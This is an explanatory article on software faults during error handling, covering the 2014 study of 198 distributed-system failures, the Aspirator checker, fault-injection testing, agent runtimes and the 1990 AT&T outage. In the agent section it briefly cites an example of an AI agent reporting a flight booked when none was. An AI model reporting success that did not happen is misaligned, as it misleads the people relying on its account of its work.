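# Faults during error handling and catastrophic software failures

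## Errors, error handlers and two kinds of second fault

Error-handling code deals with problems such as a failed disk write, a dropped network connection or a reply that never arrives. Large computer systems run on thousands of machines, some of which are always breaking, so their designers write code to keep the system running when a part fails. This code usually works, but some of the worst outages start when it does not. A small fault that the system could easily have survived triggers the error handler, and then either the handler has a bug or something else fails while it runs. Engineers have long studied such cases in databases and file systems, and more recently in language models that operate other software.

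### One disk error, step by step

An online shop runs a program that writes each new order to a file on disk A. The disk has a worn patch, which does no harm for months because no order is written there. Eventually the program tries to write an order to that patch. The disk cannot store the data, and the operating system, which controls the hardware for all programs, returns an error code instead of the usual confirmation. The program contains a few lines of code for this case. They write the order to a second disk, disk B, and the customer sees the normal thank-you page.

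*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a 2014 study of outages by Yuan, Luo and colleagues, defines a fault as the initial cause of the trouble, such as broken hardware, a software bug or a wrong setting. An error is the abnormal behaviour that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is a malfunction that users or operators notice, and it is catastrophic if it prevents all or most users from using the system normally. In the example, the worn patch is a fault, the error code is an error, and the few lines are an error handler. The customer would have experienced a failure if the order had vanished.

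*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out an older, more general vocabulary, in which a fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. Its definition of "error" is also wider, covering any part of the system's state that could lead to a failure. A garbled order sitting unread on the disk is therefore an error even if no error code has appeared. Signalled errors matter most for error handling, because a handler runs only in response to a signal.

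Whether an event is called a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The lost write is a failure of the disk to the maker of disk A, but an external fault to the shop's program. Papers on testing differ in their wording for this reason. *FATE and DESTINI*, by Gunawi, Do and colleagues, refers to injecting "failures" where others use "faults".

*Compiler-directed Program-fault Coverage for Highly Available Java Internet Services*, by Fu, Martin and colleagues, describes how an error handler comes to run in Java, a common programming language. The programmer encloses risky operations in a block marked `try` and attaches one or more blocks marked `catch`, each for a certain type of error. If a read or write fails, it "throws an exception", which means that it returns no value and the program jumps straight to the matching `catch` block. If the current code has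 no such block, the search moves to the code that called it, then to that code's caller, and so on.

Several layers of software lie between the hardware and the handler, and they can hide a fault or delay the resulting error. A file system that keeps every file on two disks may hide a disk fault completely, so that the program's own handler never runs. If the system has already read part of a file into memory, reads continue to succeed after the disk has broken, until the stored data runs out. The error then appears in a later operation, which may have a different handler.

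Recovery is everything that happens between the error and the system's return to a correct state. It includes more than the handler's work and may continue for hours after the handler finishes. Avižienis and colleagues divide it into dealing with the error and dealing with the fault. To deal with the error, the program can roll back to a saved earlier state, roll forward to a new working state, or use a spare copy to make up for the damage. To deal with the fault, it can stop using disk A. The order is safe on disk B within milliseconds, but until someone replaces disk A, the shop has no backup if disk B fails.

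### A bug in the handler, or a second broken disk

"A fault during error handling" can mean two things, and the shop can show both. Suppose first that the programmer had written this:

```
try:
    write(order, disk_A)
except DiskError:
    log("could not write order")
send_confirmation(customer)
```

(`except` is Python's word for `catch`.) When disk A returns its error, the program logs it and continues to the last line. The customer receives a confirmation for an order that was never saved. Disk B works throughout, but the program never uses it. This is a handler defect, a bug that has been in the error handler from the start and does harm only when an error makes the handler run.

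Now suppose the handler is sound. It writes the order to disk B, and the program confirms the order only after one of the two writes has succeeded. While the handler is running, disk B breaks too. The order is lost, although all the code worked as intended. This is a fault during recovery, meaning a new external fault that occurs during recovery from an earlier one.

Both cases contain two faults, since a software bug is a fault too, but the timing differs. A handler defect exists before the disk fault that activates it, and may have been dormant in the code for years. A fault during recovery occurs after the disk fault that started the recovery. Rerunning the case with disk B healthy distinguishes them. If the order still disappears, the handler has a defect.

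Avižienis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they list how protection against faults can fall short. Either the protective mechanism contains a development fault, or its designers assumed different faults from the ones that occur. For example, they may have assumed that two parts would fail independently, when disks A and B share a power supply. Recovery can also make the second fault more likely, because disk B now has to handle the writes of both disks.

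The distinction between the two kinds of second fault depends on what the designers undertook to survive. If the shop promised to keep orders safe through the loss of any two disks, a handler with no plan for the loss of disk B is itself defective. But every design has a limit, since a third disk can break too, and beyond that limit it makes little sense to call the handler defective. Relatedly, Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept because the mechanisms that protect a system need protection against faults of their own.

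The two can also combine. For example, a handler might save the order to disk B but mistakenly mark disk B as the broken one. The order is safe and no customer notices. Maintenance staff then remove disk B, the healthy disk, and with it the only copy of the order. The first fault was enough to trigger the handler's mistake, but the order was lost only after a second event.

Yuan and colleagues found that wrong error handling lay behind 92% of the catastrophic failures in their sample. That figure does not estimate how often a second, outside fault arrives during recovery. Gunawi and colleagues built a tool that injects several faults into one run, including pairs in which the second can occur only because of the first. It creates faults during recovery and also exposes handler defects, since the first injected fault makes the handlers run.

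### Why handlers get less testing

Programmers test a program's normal operation more than its error handlers. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, treat this as well known, and Zhong, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models*, use the programmers' term "happy paths" for the normal cases. Hora and Fraser point out that not every exception signals a problem. Some programs use exceptions to answer routine questions, such as whether one folder is inside another, and the code that handles them is exercised often. The handlers that programmers neglect are the ones for rare events.

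Error handlers rarely run, so normal use seldom exposes their bugs. A bug in the code that takes orders would come to light on the first day, while a bug in the code that handles a broken disk stays hidden until a disk breaks. Marinescu and Candea (2011), in *Efficient Testing of Recovery Code Using Fault Injection*, write that recovery code is hard to test in the laboratory and seldom runs in the field, yet must work flawlessly when it does run.

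Error-handling code is hard to test because a tester cannot cause the error by ordinary means. A tester can check how the shop's program handles an impossible delivery date by typing one in, but cannot make a disk fail by typing something into the order form. Marinescu, Banabic and Candea note in *An Extensible Technique for High-Precision Testing of Recovery Code* that most such errors are unrelated to the program's input and arise in layers of software beneath it.

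Even with a broken disk, the tester may not get the system into the state needed to test the error handler. An error can leave an order half written, or leave disks A and B with different versions of the same file, and normal runs never produce those states. Some handlers run only after an unusual sequence of events has put the system into an unusual state. Yuan and colleagues add that some states arise only in systems that have been running for a long time.

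There are also human reasons. Yuan and colleagues found that some programmers were sure an error could not happen. In HBase, a database that spreads its data over many machines, one handler contained only the comment "Will never happen". The code above it created a time range from a given moment to the next tick of the clock, and it could raise an error only if the end came before the beginning. This could happen because a computer stores the time as a number in a fixed amount of space, and adding one to the largest number that fits wraps it round to a negative one. Ignoring the error could have lost data. In other cases, programmers did not know why an outside component might raise an error, or they put off writing the handler because they had a release date to meet.

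### Causing faults on purpose

Because errors are rare, fault injection causes faults deliberately to show how a system responds. It seldom requires breaking hardware. In the tool that Marinescu and colleagues describe, a thin layer of software sits between the program and its libraries, the shared collections of code through which most programs reach disks and networks. When the program tries to read a file, the layer intercepts the request and either passes it on or returns an error code, along with any other side effects of a real error. If the layer returns an error, the program's error handler runs as it would after a real one.

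A tester has to decide which fault to inject, in which request and when. Each place in an execution where a fault could be injected, such as a particular disk write, is an injection point. Trying all of them is rarely feasible, and a random choice is unlikely to hit a bug in reasonable time. Linux has built-in tools for fault injection. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure*, a tester can make a chosen disk return errors with a set probability, or make the N-th vulnerable step of a task fail. With the second method, the tester can fail the first such step of an operation, then the second, and so on until a run finishes with no fault injected.

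Injecting an error that could never occur in reality leads programmers to spend time on bugs that do not matter. The tester also needs a statement of what should have happened, as Gunawi and colleagues stress. A crash is obvious, but a test can detect a lost order only by comparing the confirmations with the contents of the disks. That check must be timed carefully, because a recovering system may briefly violate its own rules and still end up correct.

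Faults during recovery are also harder to inject. The shop's program never writes to disk B in a normal run, so a list of injection points from that run does not include that write. The tester has to make disk A fail first and see what the program does next.

### Agents, tool calls and the agent runtime

A language model produces text in response to text, so it cannot save an order or read a disk on its own. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, by requesting actions from outside software, called tools, and reading the results. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to other programs, gives database queries and computations as typical uses. A tool call is one request together with its reply.

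The model only writes the request. Ordinary software around it executes the call, may repeat it if it goes wrong, records it and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents, calls this software the agent runtime. Anthropic, which develops language models, calls it a harness in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and observes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together.

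A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps in one attempt at a task. It can end with the agent reporting success when the task has failed. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database contains no reservation.

In an agent, either the runtime or the model can therefore respond to an error. Suppose that an agent now runs the shop's order desk, and that disk A breaks during a call to the tool that saves orders. The runtime may catch the error and repeat the call without showing the error to the model. Or it may pass the error message to the model, which then has to decide what to do. The standard provides for both. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that the model reads a "tool error" and can recover from it, but that a "protocol error" never reaches the model. Designers choose which errors the model sees. For example, Model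 Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* records a decision to show the model its own badly formed requests so that it can correct them and try again.

In the runtime, handler defects and faults during recovery look the same as in the shop's program, because the runtime is ordinary code with handlers in it. The model is a harder case because it has no `except` block that a programmer could read and repair. It composes a new response to each error, so it may handle the same broken disk well on one attempt and badly on the next. The closest equivalent of a handler defect in a model is a tendency to respond wrongly to a certain error, which one can estimate only from many attempts. A fault during recovery means the same as before. For example, while the agent is still working around the loss of disk A, the tool it is using instead stops working too.

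## The 2014 study of 198 failures in five distributed systems

The 92% figure in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* concerns ordinary software with no language model. Yuan and colleagues studied failures in five open-source programs that many organisations use to store and process large amounts of data. HDFS is a file system, HBase and Cassandra are databases, MapReduce divides a large computation among many machines, and Redis keeps data in memory for fast access. All five are distributed systems, in which one service runs on many machines, called nodes, that together form a cluster. Every system except Cassandra has a master node, which the cluster can replace automatically if it fails.

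### How the researchers chose the failures

Open-source developers record each problem as a ticket in a public issue tracker. Yuan and colleagues counted 17,216 reported failures for the five systems. They considered only tickets with a priority of "Blocker", "Critical" or "Major", and excluded those from before 2010 to keep out problems from the systems' early days. They also dropped tickets reported by the developer assigned to fix them, because those problems had probably come up in testing rather than in real use. They drew 198 of the remaining tickets at random, about 40 per system.

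Two inspectors separately studied each failure's ticket, developer discussion, logs, source code and fix, then agreed on a diagnosis. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures by hand. Yuan, Luo and colleagues published the diagnoses in *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*, so readers can check the classifications.

The researchers judged 48 of the 198 failures catastrophic. They excluded even a bug that left every block of data with too few backup copies if users could still read and write. Of the 48, 19 involved actual or potential data loss, 17 were unexpected shutdowns, 9 were hangs, 2 made the system extremely slow and 1 produced wrong results. HBase had 21 of the catastrophic failures, HDFS 9, MapReduce and Redis 8 each, and Cassandra 2.

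### What went wrong in the handlers

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures, the software signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Yuan and colleagues found that the programmers had anticipated nearly all of these errors, and that the code failed to check for only one, in Redis.

| How the handling went wrong | Share of the 48 | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% | 12 |
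| The handler caught too broad a class of errors and shut the system down | 8% | 4 |
| The handler contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% | 1 |
| The logic was wrong in a way specific to the system, and running the handler in a test would have exposed it | 23% | 11 |
| Complex bugs | 34% | 16 |

The paper gives only percentages, and the case numbers are the whole numbers that fit them. (Sixteen of 48 is nearer 33%, but 34% makes the column add up to 92%.)

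Error handlers did not cause the four remaining catastrophic failures. In three, servers wrongly sent fatal exceptions that stopped all the clients, whose own error handling was correct. In the fourth, a bug disabled DNS caching and severely slowed the whole system.

In the single "TODO" case, an unfinished error handler was enough to hang jobs across a cluster of 4,000 nodes. The handler was in programs that depended on MapReduce's resource manager, and it only logged a message when the manager restarted, which was rare. The user who reported the problem had to log in to each node to kill the leftover processes.

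One of the ignored errors caused HBase users to lose data. HBase keeps a table in pieces called regions, and splits a region in two once it grows past a set size. It first removes the old region's entry from an index called META, then creates the new regions. In the reported failure, an unreliable file system caused an exception between these two steps. The handler wrote "split failed.." to the log and did nothing else. The index now listed neither the old region nor the new ones, so the data appeared to users to be gone. The developers fixed this by adding one line that tries the split again.

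The over-broad catch brought down an entire HDFS cluster. HDFS stores the contents of files on machines called datanodes, while a machine called the namenode keeps track of where everything is. Each datanode has to register with the namenode, and the code for this looked roughly like so:

```
try {
    namenode.registerDatanode();
} catch (Throwable t) {
    System.exit(-1);
}
```

The shutdown in the last step made sense only for the error raised when a datanode is running an incompatible version of the software. But the handler caught `Throwable`, which covers every error in Java. When a glitch in the namenode caused a different exception, every datanode shut itself down, although retrying the registration would probably have worked. The developers added a separate handler that retries after that exception. Yuan and colleagues still consider the result bad practice, because the catch-all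 remains and later changes to the code may introduce new exceptions that it would catch.

A third failure, also in HDFS, was one of the complex bugs. HDFS stores several copies of each block of data, along with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data and used to detect changes. One client machine had faulty memory that garbled whatever the client read. When the client fetched a block from the first datanode, the checksum did not match, so the client reported that copy to the namenode as corrupt. It then did the same with the copies on the second and third datanodes. With all three copies reported as corrupt, the namenode marked the block as unrecoverable and refused it to every other client, although the copies on disk were intact. The faulty client reported almost every block it read, so everyone lost access to large amounts of data.

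This handler worked in the usual case, in which one disk has gone bad and the other copies are sound. Its designers had not considered that the machine reporting the corruption might itself be faulty. The namenode should have had the datanodes check their own copies before acting on the report. A test that only ran each line of the handler would not have revealed the problem, since each line did what its author intended.

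In each of these three cases, one outside fault and an existing bug in the handler were enough to cause the failure. Other failures in the sample also depended on an event during recovery, which in one HBase case was the return of a healthy server rather than a second fault. The master had lost contact with the server, assumed it was dead and recovered its data from its log. The server then came back online, started a new log file and accepted new writes from clients. The master had recovered only the old log, so the new writes were lost when it assigned the region to a different server.

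### Testing the word "dominant"

Yuan and colleagues call bugs in error handling "the dominant cause of today's catastrophic failures". The same sample can also be used to estimate roughly how often a mishandled error ends in catastrophe, which that claim does not cover.

The other 150 failures were not catastrophic, and wrong error handling played a part in 25% of them, which is 37 or 38 failures. Taking the midpoint gives this table:

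| | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Total | Share catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong error handling | 44 | 37.5 | 81.5 | 44 ÷ 81.5 = 54% |
| No wrong error handling | 4 | 112.5 | 116.5 | 4 ÷ 116.5 = 3% |
| All failures | 48 | 150 | 198 | 48 ÷ 198 = 24% |

In the sample, a failure that involved incorrect error handling was about 16 times as likely to be catastrophic as one that did not. Rounding or a few disputed classifications would not remove a difference that large.

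However, the table contains only problems that somebody reported. Nobody opens a ticket when a handler deals with an error correctly, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their findings. Mishandled errors that did no visible harm are also missing. The 54% therefore does not measure the chance that a mishandled error will bring down a running system, and the true chance is probably much lower. The study also does not show that handlers contain more bugs per line than other code.

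A high percentage was also, in a sense, to be expected, because a fault can hardly take down a whole cluster built to survive broken parts unless the error handlers fail to stop it. It is more surprising that many of the mistakes were so simple. Designers may have to accept that a client with faulty memory will occasionally cause a failure they couldn't prevent, but they shouldn't have to accept failures caused by empty handlers.

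Forty-eight cases is also a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for 44 out of 48 runs from roughly 80% to 97%. Yuan and colleagues quote a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points, but that applies to percentages of all 198 failures, not of the catastrophic ones alone.

Wrong error handling accounts for most of the catastrophic failures both in HBase, which had 21 of the 48 (44%), and in the other four systems combined. If all four exceptions came from HBase, wrong handling would still account for 17 of its 21 catastrophic failures, or 81%. If all four came from the other systems, it would account for 23 of their 27, or 85%. The researchers drew about 40 failures from each system, even though HBase had 5,804 reports and Redis 1,192. The pooled percentages therefore give each system about equal weight and do not estimate the rates among all 17,216 reports.

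The sample is also narrow, since all five are open-source systems for handling data. It underrepresents configuration problems, because users tend to report these on discussion forums rather than in the issue tracker. The failure records of large commercial services are private, so the researchers could offer only anecdotes from published accounts. One was a Facebook outage of about two and a half hours, which the company blamed on the handling of an error condition.

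### Is everything an error-handling bug?

A sceptic could object that the category "incorrect error handling" is too wide. In a large distributed system, an error handler may start a recovery procedure that calls other procedures, and so on, until most of the program can be reached from some handler. Nearly any bug could then count as incorrect error handling, and a figure of 92% would mean little.

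Yuan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that one can find many of the bugs by reading the `catch` blocks without following the calls any further, and that there are not so many blocks to read (HDFS has 2,652). The three kinds of trivial mistake, in particular, are visible in the blocks themselves.

This is a good answer for the 17 trivial cases, and a fairly good one for the 11 in which running the handler once in a test would have exposed the bug. It is weaker for the 16 complex bugs. The HDFS failure with the faulty memory, for example, is arguably a flaw in the protocol between client and namenode that happens to involve error reporting. Excluding all 16 leaves 28 of the 48 catastrophic failures, or 58%. That figure is more useful for deciding what to test, because it covers the mistakes a programmer could have caught with modest effort.

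### Aspirator

The researchers built a tool called Aspirator to detect the trivial mistakes. It is a static checker, so it examines a program without running it. Aspirator goes through compiled Java code instruction by instruction and works out which `catch` block would receive each exception that an instruction can throw. It warns if the block is empty or only writes to the log, if it catches a broad class of exceptions and then shuts the program down, or if it contains "TODO" or "FIXME", which programmers use to mark unfinished work.

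An empty block can be harmless. For example, the programmer may check on the next line whether the operation produced a result and handle the problem there. Aspirator detects simple versions of this pattern and gives no warning. For their tests, the researchers also configured it to ignore missing-file exceptions, which seldom indicate a real error, and exceptions that occur when a program is already shutting down.

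Yuan and colleagues calculate that Aspirator would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems if developers had used it and fixed what it found. This figure is weak evidence of how well the tool works in general, because the researchers derived its rules from these same failures. Their more informative test was on other code, the latest stable versions of nine systems, which together contain 36,745 `catch` blocks. Each run took less than 15 seconds on a laptop.

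The tool gave 615 warnings. The researchers classed 121 as bugs, meaning they could establish how the handler would turn the exception into a failure. They classed 379 as bad practices because they didn't know the systems well enough to tell what would follow, and the other 115 as false positives. In one of the new bugs, HDFS ignored an error while replaying its record of recent changes, which could silently lose data. In another, HBase failed to release a lock on a table, logged this and carried on, so every server that needed the table could wait forever. Most of the nine systems already used FindBugs, a checker with more than 400 rules.

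The team reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70, and rejected 17. They had not responded to the other 11 when the paper appeared. The acceptance rate of 84% (143 of 171) is high for an automatic checker, but the team chose what to report and left out most of the bad practices.

Some developers welcomed the reports, but others disagreed with the premise. One wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". The objection has some merit. If a program cannot delete a temporary file, ignoring the exception may be sensible, yet a rule that forbids empty handlers treats this case the same as the HBase region split. Extra handling code can also contain bugs. The researchers reply with cases like the "Will never happen" handler in HBase, and add that even a correct judgement may become wrong as the code changes. When they ran Aspirator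 on its own source code, it found five empty handlers, which they had added only to get the code to compile.

The HBase developer Stack responded to the paper by opening a ticket, *Review in source the paper "Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures"*, which proposed that the project search its whole code base for such mistakes and perhaps run Aspirator on every proposed change. Ding Yuan, the paper's first author, attached lists of warnings and a patch. On the project's mailing list, Stack, signing as St.Ack, made the review a critical item for version 1.0 and noted that an earlier ticket already had fixes for problems that Aspirator had found. The developers eventually closed the review as "Implemented".

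Aspirator found 121 of these trivial mistakes, about one in every 300 `catch` blocks. Cassandra had both the lowest rate of bugs, 2 in 4,365 handlers, and the fewest catastrophic failures, which Yuan and colleagues credit to its developers' careful habits. But HDFS had nearly three times HBase's rate of bugs, 24 in 2,652 handlers compared with 16 in 4,995, yet HBase had more than twice as many catastrophic failures. The number of faulty handlers is evidently not a good predictor of which system will fail badly, since much depends on which handlers are faulty and how often the errors they handle occur.

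### Starting from the handler

A static checker finds only the trivial mistakes. To find more, a tester has to make the error handlers run. Yuan and colleagues argue against the "top-down" method that most tools use, which is to start the system, give it a workload and inject errors as it runs. Even a tool such as FATE, which chooses its injection points intelligently, relies on the tester to supply the workload.

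The sample gives some idea of how hard it is to reach the unusual states in which a bad error handler does harm. Of the failures, 77% needed more than one input event, such as starting a service, writing a file or losing a node. The order of the events mattered in 88% of those, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. Of all the failures, 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time.

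The researchers prefer to work "bottom-up", with the tester picking an error handler and working backwards to a test that makes it run. One of their HBase cases shows why. The master assigned a region to a server, which opened it. That server died while the master was recording this in ZooKeeper, a separate service that keeps the nodes of a cluster in agreement. The master gave the region to another server, which also opened it. When the master then tried to update the record, it caused an exception, and the handler responded by aborting, which took down the cluster. A tester who injected faults at random might wait a very long time for this rare sequence, but any test that raised the exception, by any means, would have exposed the problem in the handler at once.

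The 23% of catastrophic failures in the table's fourth row are all of this type. Testers would have found them with full statement coverage of the error handlers, meaning tests that execute every line in them at least once. The paper suggests constructing such tests with symbolic execution, which analyses a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs and solves for inputs that lead to a chosen line. It also recommends that programmers review one another's error-handling code.

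The other findings suggest that a tester who knows what to look for could reproduce most of these failures without a large cluster or many attempts. Three nodes were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and 74% were certain to occur once the right events happened in the right order. The researchers judged that developers could reproduce 77% with a unit test, a small automated test of one part of a program.

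However, Yuan and colleagues proposed the bottom-up method without building it or comparing it with fault injection on the same code. Their sample cannot show which method works better either, because Hadoop, the project that includes HDFS and MapReduce, already had its own framework for injecting errors. The failures that reached the tracker are likely to be the ones that framework missed, and nobody counted how many others it caught. A test that only reaches the handler would also not help with the complex bugs, where the handler does what its developers intended but that behavior is wrong.

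Two later studies disagree somewhat about how hard it is to time a simulated fault so that it exposes a bug. Chen, Dou and colleagues, in *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, examined 210 bugs in how programs create, pass on and handle exceptions. They could trigger 85 of them by causing the error before the system started or while it was in any settled state, and another 96 depended on the state of only one node. They conclude that simple simulated faults can expose most such bugs. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, examined 103 bugs in recovery from node crashes. In 32 of them, the crash could come while the cluster was in a settled state. In 53, it had to come when the crashing node was in a certain state, and in 18 it also depended on the states of other nodes. They expect random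 exploration to work poorly and recommend aiming crashes at moments known to be dangerous, such as halfway through writing a group of files.

Ordinary test suites do little of either. Hora and Fraser ran the tests of 25 Python systems and recorded 17.9 million calls to methods, which are named pieces of a program that other code can call. About 21% of the methods raised an exception at least once. Among these, the median method raised one in only about 10% of its calls. The study did not measure whether the handlers then responded correctly.

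### Earlier and later counts

No other study below reports a share near 92%, but none of them measured quite the same thing, so their lower figures do not refute it.

The earliest comparison is with MVS, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. *Software defects and their impact on system availability* (Sullivan and Chillarege, 1991) studied defects that users had reported between 1986 and 1989. According to Yuan and colleagues, it found that incorrect error recovery caused 21% of the failures and 36% of those with high impact. The share rises with severity, as it does in the 2014 sample, though far less steeply. The study mainly compared ordinary defects with "overlays", which corrupt a program's memory and had a much higher impact on average. "High impact" is also a broader category than an outage for most users. A mainframe operating system has no cluster of spare machines to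 fall back on, so one would expect more of its serious failures to come directly from the original fault.

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *What Bugs Live in the Cloud?*, read 21,399 tickets from six systems, including all those in Yuan and colleagues' study except Redis, and classified the 3,655 that described real and important problems. Error-handling bugs made up 18% of the software bugs. A shorter version of the study, *What Bugs Live in the Cloud?* (2015), reports that software bugs were involved in 87% of the problems, so error-handling bugs made up about 16% of all problems.

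The comparable figure from the 2014 sample is the share among all its failures, severe or not, which is 81.5 out of 198, or 41%, rather than 92%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the teams counted. Yuan and colleagues followed each failure from its first cause to its effect on the user and noted whether the software mishandled an error anywhere along the way. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues labelled the type of bug. If two processes interfered with each other and caused an exception, and a handler then ignored it, they might have recorded only the interference. They also report 139 "killer bugs", which hit several nodes or the entire cluster at once. These made up about 4% of their problems, while catastrophic failures made up 24% of the 2014 sample, so the two teams clearly studied different mixes of cases.

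In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Liu, Lu and colleagues studied severe incidents in the live operation of Microsoft's commercial cloud service, Azure. According to a 2019 summary with the same title, software bugs caused 112 of these incidents in six months of 2018, and 31% of the bugs concerned the detection or handling of faults. Because software bugs caused only about 40% of all severe incidents, bugs in fault detection or handling accounted for about 12% of the total.

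Even the 31% is broader in one way than Yuan and colleagues' category, since it includes components that hung unnoticed and data that was silently corrupted. Only 43% of these incidents, about 15, involved a component that reported an error the rest of the system could not handle. But Microsoft tests its services with injected faults before release, so its engineers had presumably already removed many handler defects. The kinds of mistake were similar, though. The Azure handlers ignored the error in 35% of cases and over-reacted to it in another 35%, much as in the HBase region split and the HDFS shutdown. In the other 30%, the handlers themselves had bugs, such as endless loops.

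More recent work mostly classifies incidents by what first went wrong, which almost completely hides the role of error handling. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft. According to RDEL's summary, *What makes production incidents in GenAI services different from traditional cloud incidents?*, the most common causes were infrastructure problems (27.2%), configuration errors (24.5%) and bugs in code (21.5%). Under this scheme, the HBase region split could be classified as an infrastructure problem, because an unreliable file system started it, and the empty handler would not appear in the statistics.

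The same applies to *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection of 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, GitHub, Azure and two Google services. Its categories include configuration errors, software bugs and cascading failures, but not error handling. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a literature survey, found 11 empirical studies of failures, whose main themes were slow diagnosis, complex dependencies, faulty automation and architectural debt. Faulty automation may well include bad recovery code, but the survey does not count it separately. So the lack of a recent figure like 92% is not evidence that error handlers have improved.

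A newer collection, *DDBench* (2026), does have a category for recovery. It tests how well AI agents can debug distributed systems, and "protocol and recovery failures" are its largest group, with 31.7% of 60 bugs. But the group also includes bugs in choosing a master node and in copying data between nodes. *DDBench* also selected its bugs for variety, so the percentage doesn't show how often such bugs occur.

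The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues cannot be used to estimate an overall share, because each included only the type of bug it examined, but they do show how such bugs behave. The most common mistake among Chen and colleagues' 210 exception bugs, at 41%, was handling different exceptions the same way when they needed different responses. In one case, which closely resembles the HDFS shutdown, a node in YARN, the part of Hadoop that allocates machines to jobs, shut itself down because a brief network problem kept it from registering. The fix was to make the node retry. Of the 210 bugs, 48 put nodes out of action and 31 caused actual or potential data loss.

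Of the 103 crash-recovery bugs, 11 took down the whole cluster and another 22 damaged, lost or failed to update data. Even if all 33 had met Yuan and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe, they would make up 32% of the bugs, well below the 54% in the 2014 sample. This is another reason to attribute the 54% to how that sample was collected.

Gao and colleagues also come closest to counting faults during recovery. A single crash was enough to trigger 76 of the 103 bugs. In 15 of the 103, a new crash during recovery set off the failure. The node carrying out the recovery crashed in seven of these cases, and a different node crashed in the other eight. In one HBase case, a server crashed and a second server began taking over its regions, locking them in ZooKeeper so that no other server would interfere. The second server then crashed before releasing the lock, and the regions stayed locked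 permanently.

Both kinds of second fault are present here. The second crash came from outside, but the recovery code also had a defect, because it left a lock that nothing could remove after its owner crashed. All 15 cases combine an outside crash with a defect in the recovery code, since Gao and colleagues included only bugs that had a fix. Their collection therefore excludes second crashes that no reasonable design could have survived and those that the recovery code handled correctly. The 15% is the share of known recovery bugs that appear only when a fault occurs during recovery. A tester who injected only one crash per run would have missed these bugs.

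## The AT&T outage of 1990 and the AWS outage of 2025

Recovery can also spread problems to machines that were working, as it did in AT&T's long-distance telephone network in January 1990 and at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, in October 2025. In both outages, as in the cases behind Yuan and colleagues' 92% figure, the system could have survived the first error.

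### AT&T, 15 January 1990

AT&T's network routed calls across the United States through 114 large computers called 4ESS switches. The switches set up each call by exchanging short messages over a separate signalling network.

*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relayed an account by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, that the trade magazine *Telephony* published a week after the outage. Equipment linking the New York switch to its lines developed a fault it could not correct. The switch's recovery code reinitialised the equipment, which took four to six seconds. During that time the switch accepted no new calls and sent a message saying so to the switches it was linked to. Both the fault and the switch's response to it were normal.

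The trouble began when the New York switch came back into service. Under the old software, a returning switch sent a message saying it was working again, and its neighbours checked that it was. In December, AT&T had installed new software that made this process faster. The returning switch now just started sending call-setup messages, and when the first one arrived, each neighbour updated its records to list New York as back in service. If a second call-setup message arrived during that update, the neighbour's software tried to execute a meaningless instruction, and the neighbour shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.

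The two messages had to arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other, according to the news site BTW Media, which drew on a technical explanation by AT&T. Each switch had a pair of signalling processors so that one could take over if the other failed, but both ran the same software and received the same traffic. A second pair of closely spaced messages could therefore knock out the backup while the first processor was still resetting, cutting the switch off from the signalling network.

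That switch then behaved as the New York switch had. It announced that it was out of service, reset itself, came back a few seconds later and began sending call-setup messages. Its neighbours had to update their records again, and some received two messages too close together and reset in turn. Switches that had already recovered could go down again. The pause made close pairs of messages more likely because a returning switch also sent the messages that had piled up while it was out of service, as *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995) describes.

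| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 1989 | AT&T loads the new software into all 114 switches |
| 15 January, about 2:25 p.m. | The New York switch resets, and the trouble spreads |
| About 10 p.m. | Engineers apply software overrides |
| 11:30 p.m. | Full service returns |
| 16 January | AT&T goes back to the previous version of the software |

### The misplaced `break`

Burke's paper, which he wrote as a student, traces the reset to a single line of C, the language of the switching software. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

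```
switch (message_type) {
    case INCOMING_CALL:
        if (sender_is_marked_out_of_service) {
            if (write_buffer_is_empty)
                mark_sender_in_service();
            else
                break;
        }
        locate_optional_parameters();
        break;
}
process_optional_parameters();
```

(The word `switch` here has nothing to do with telephones. It is C's way of choosing a block of code according to the value of a variable.)

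When the first message from New York arrives, the buffer is empty, so the program starts marking New York as in service. It then locates the message's optional parameters and processes them. When the second message arrives a few milliseconds later, New York is still marked as out of service and the buffer is no longer empty, so the program reaches the first `break`. In C, `break` leaves the nearest enclosing loop or `switch` statement, not just the `if` as the programmer apparently intended, so the program skips locating the parameters and goes straight to processing them. Without a valid location for them, it overwrites data that the processor needs for communication. Error-checking software detects the damage and resets the processor.

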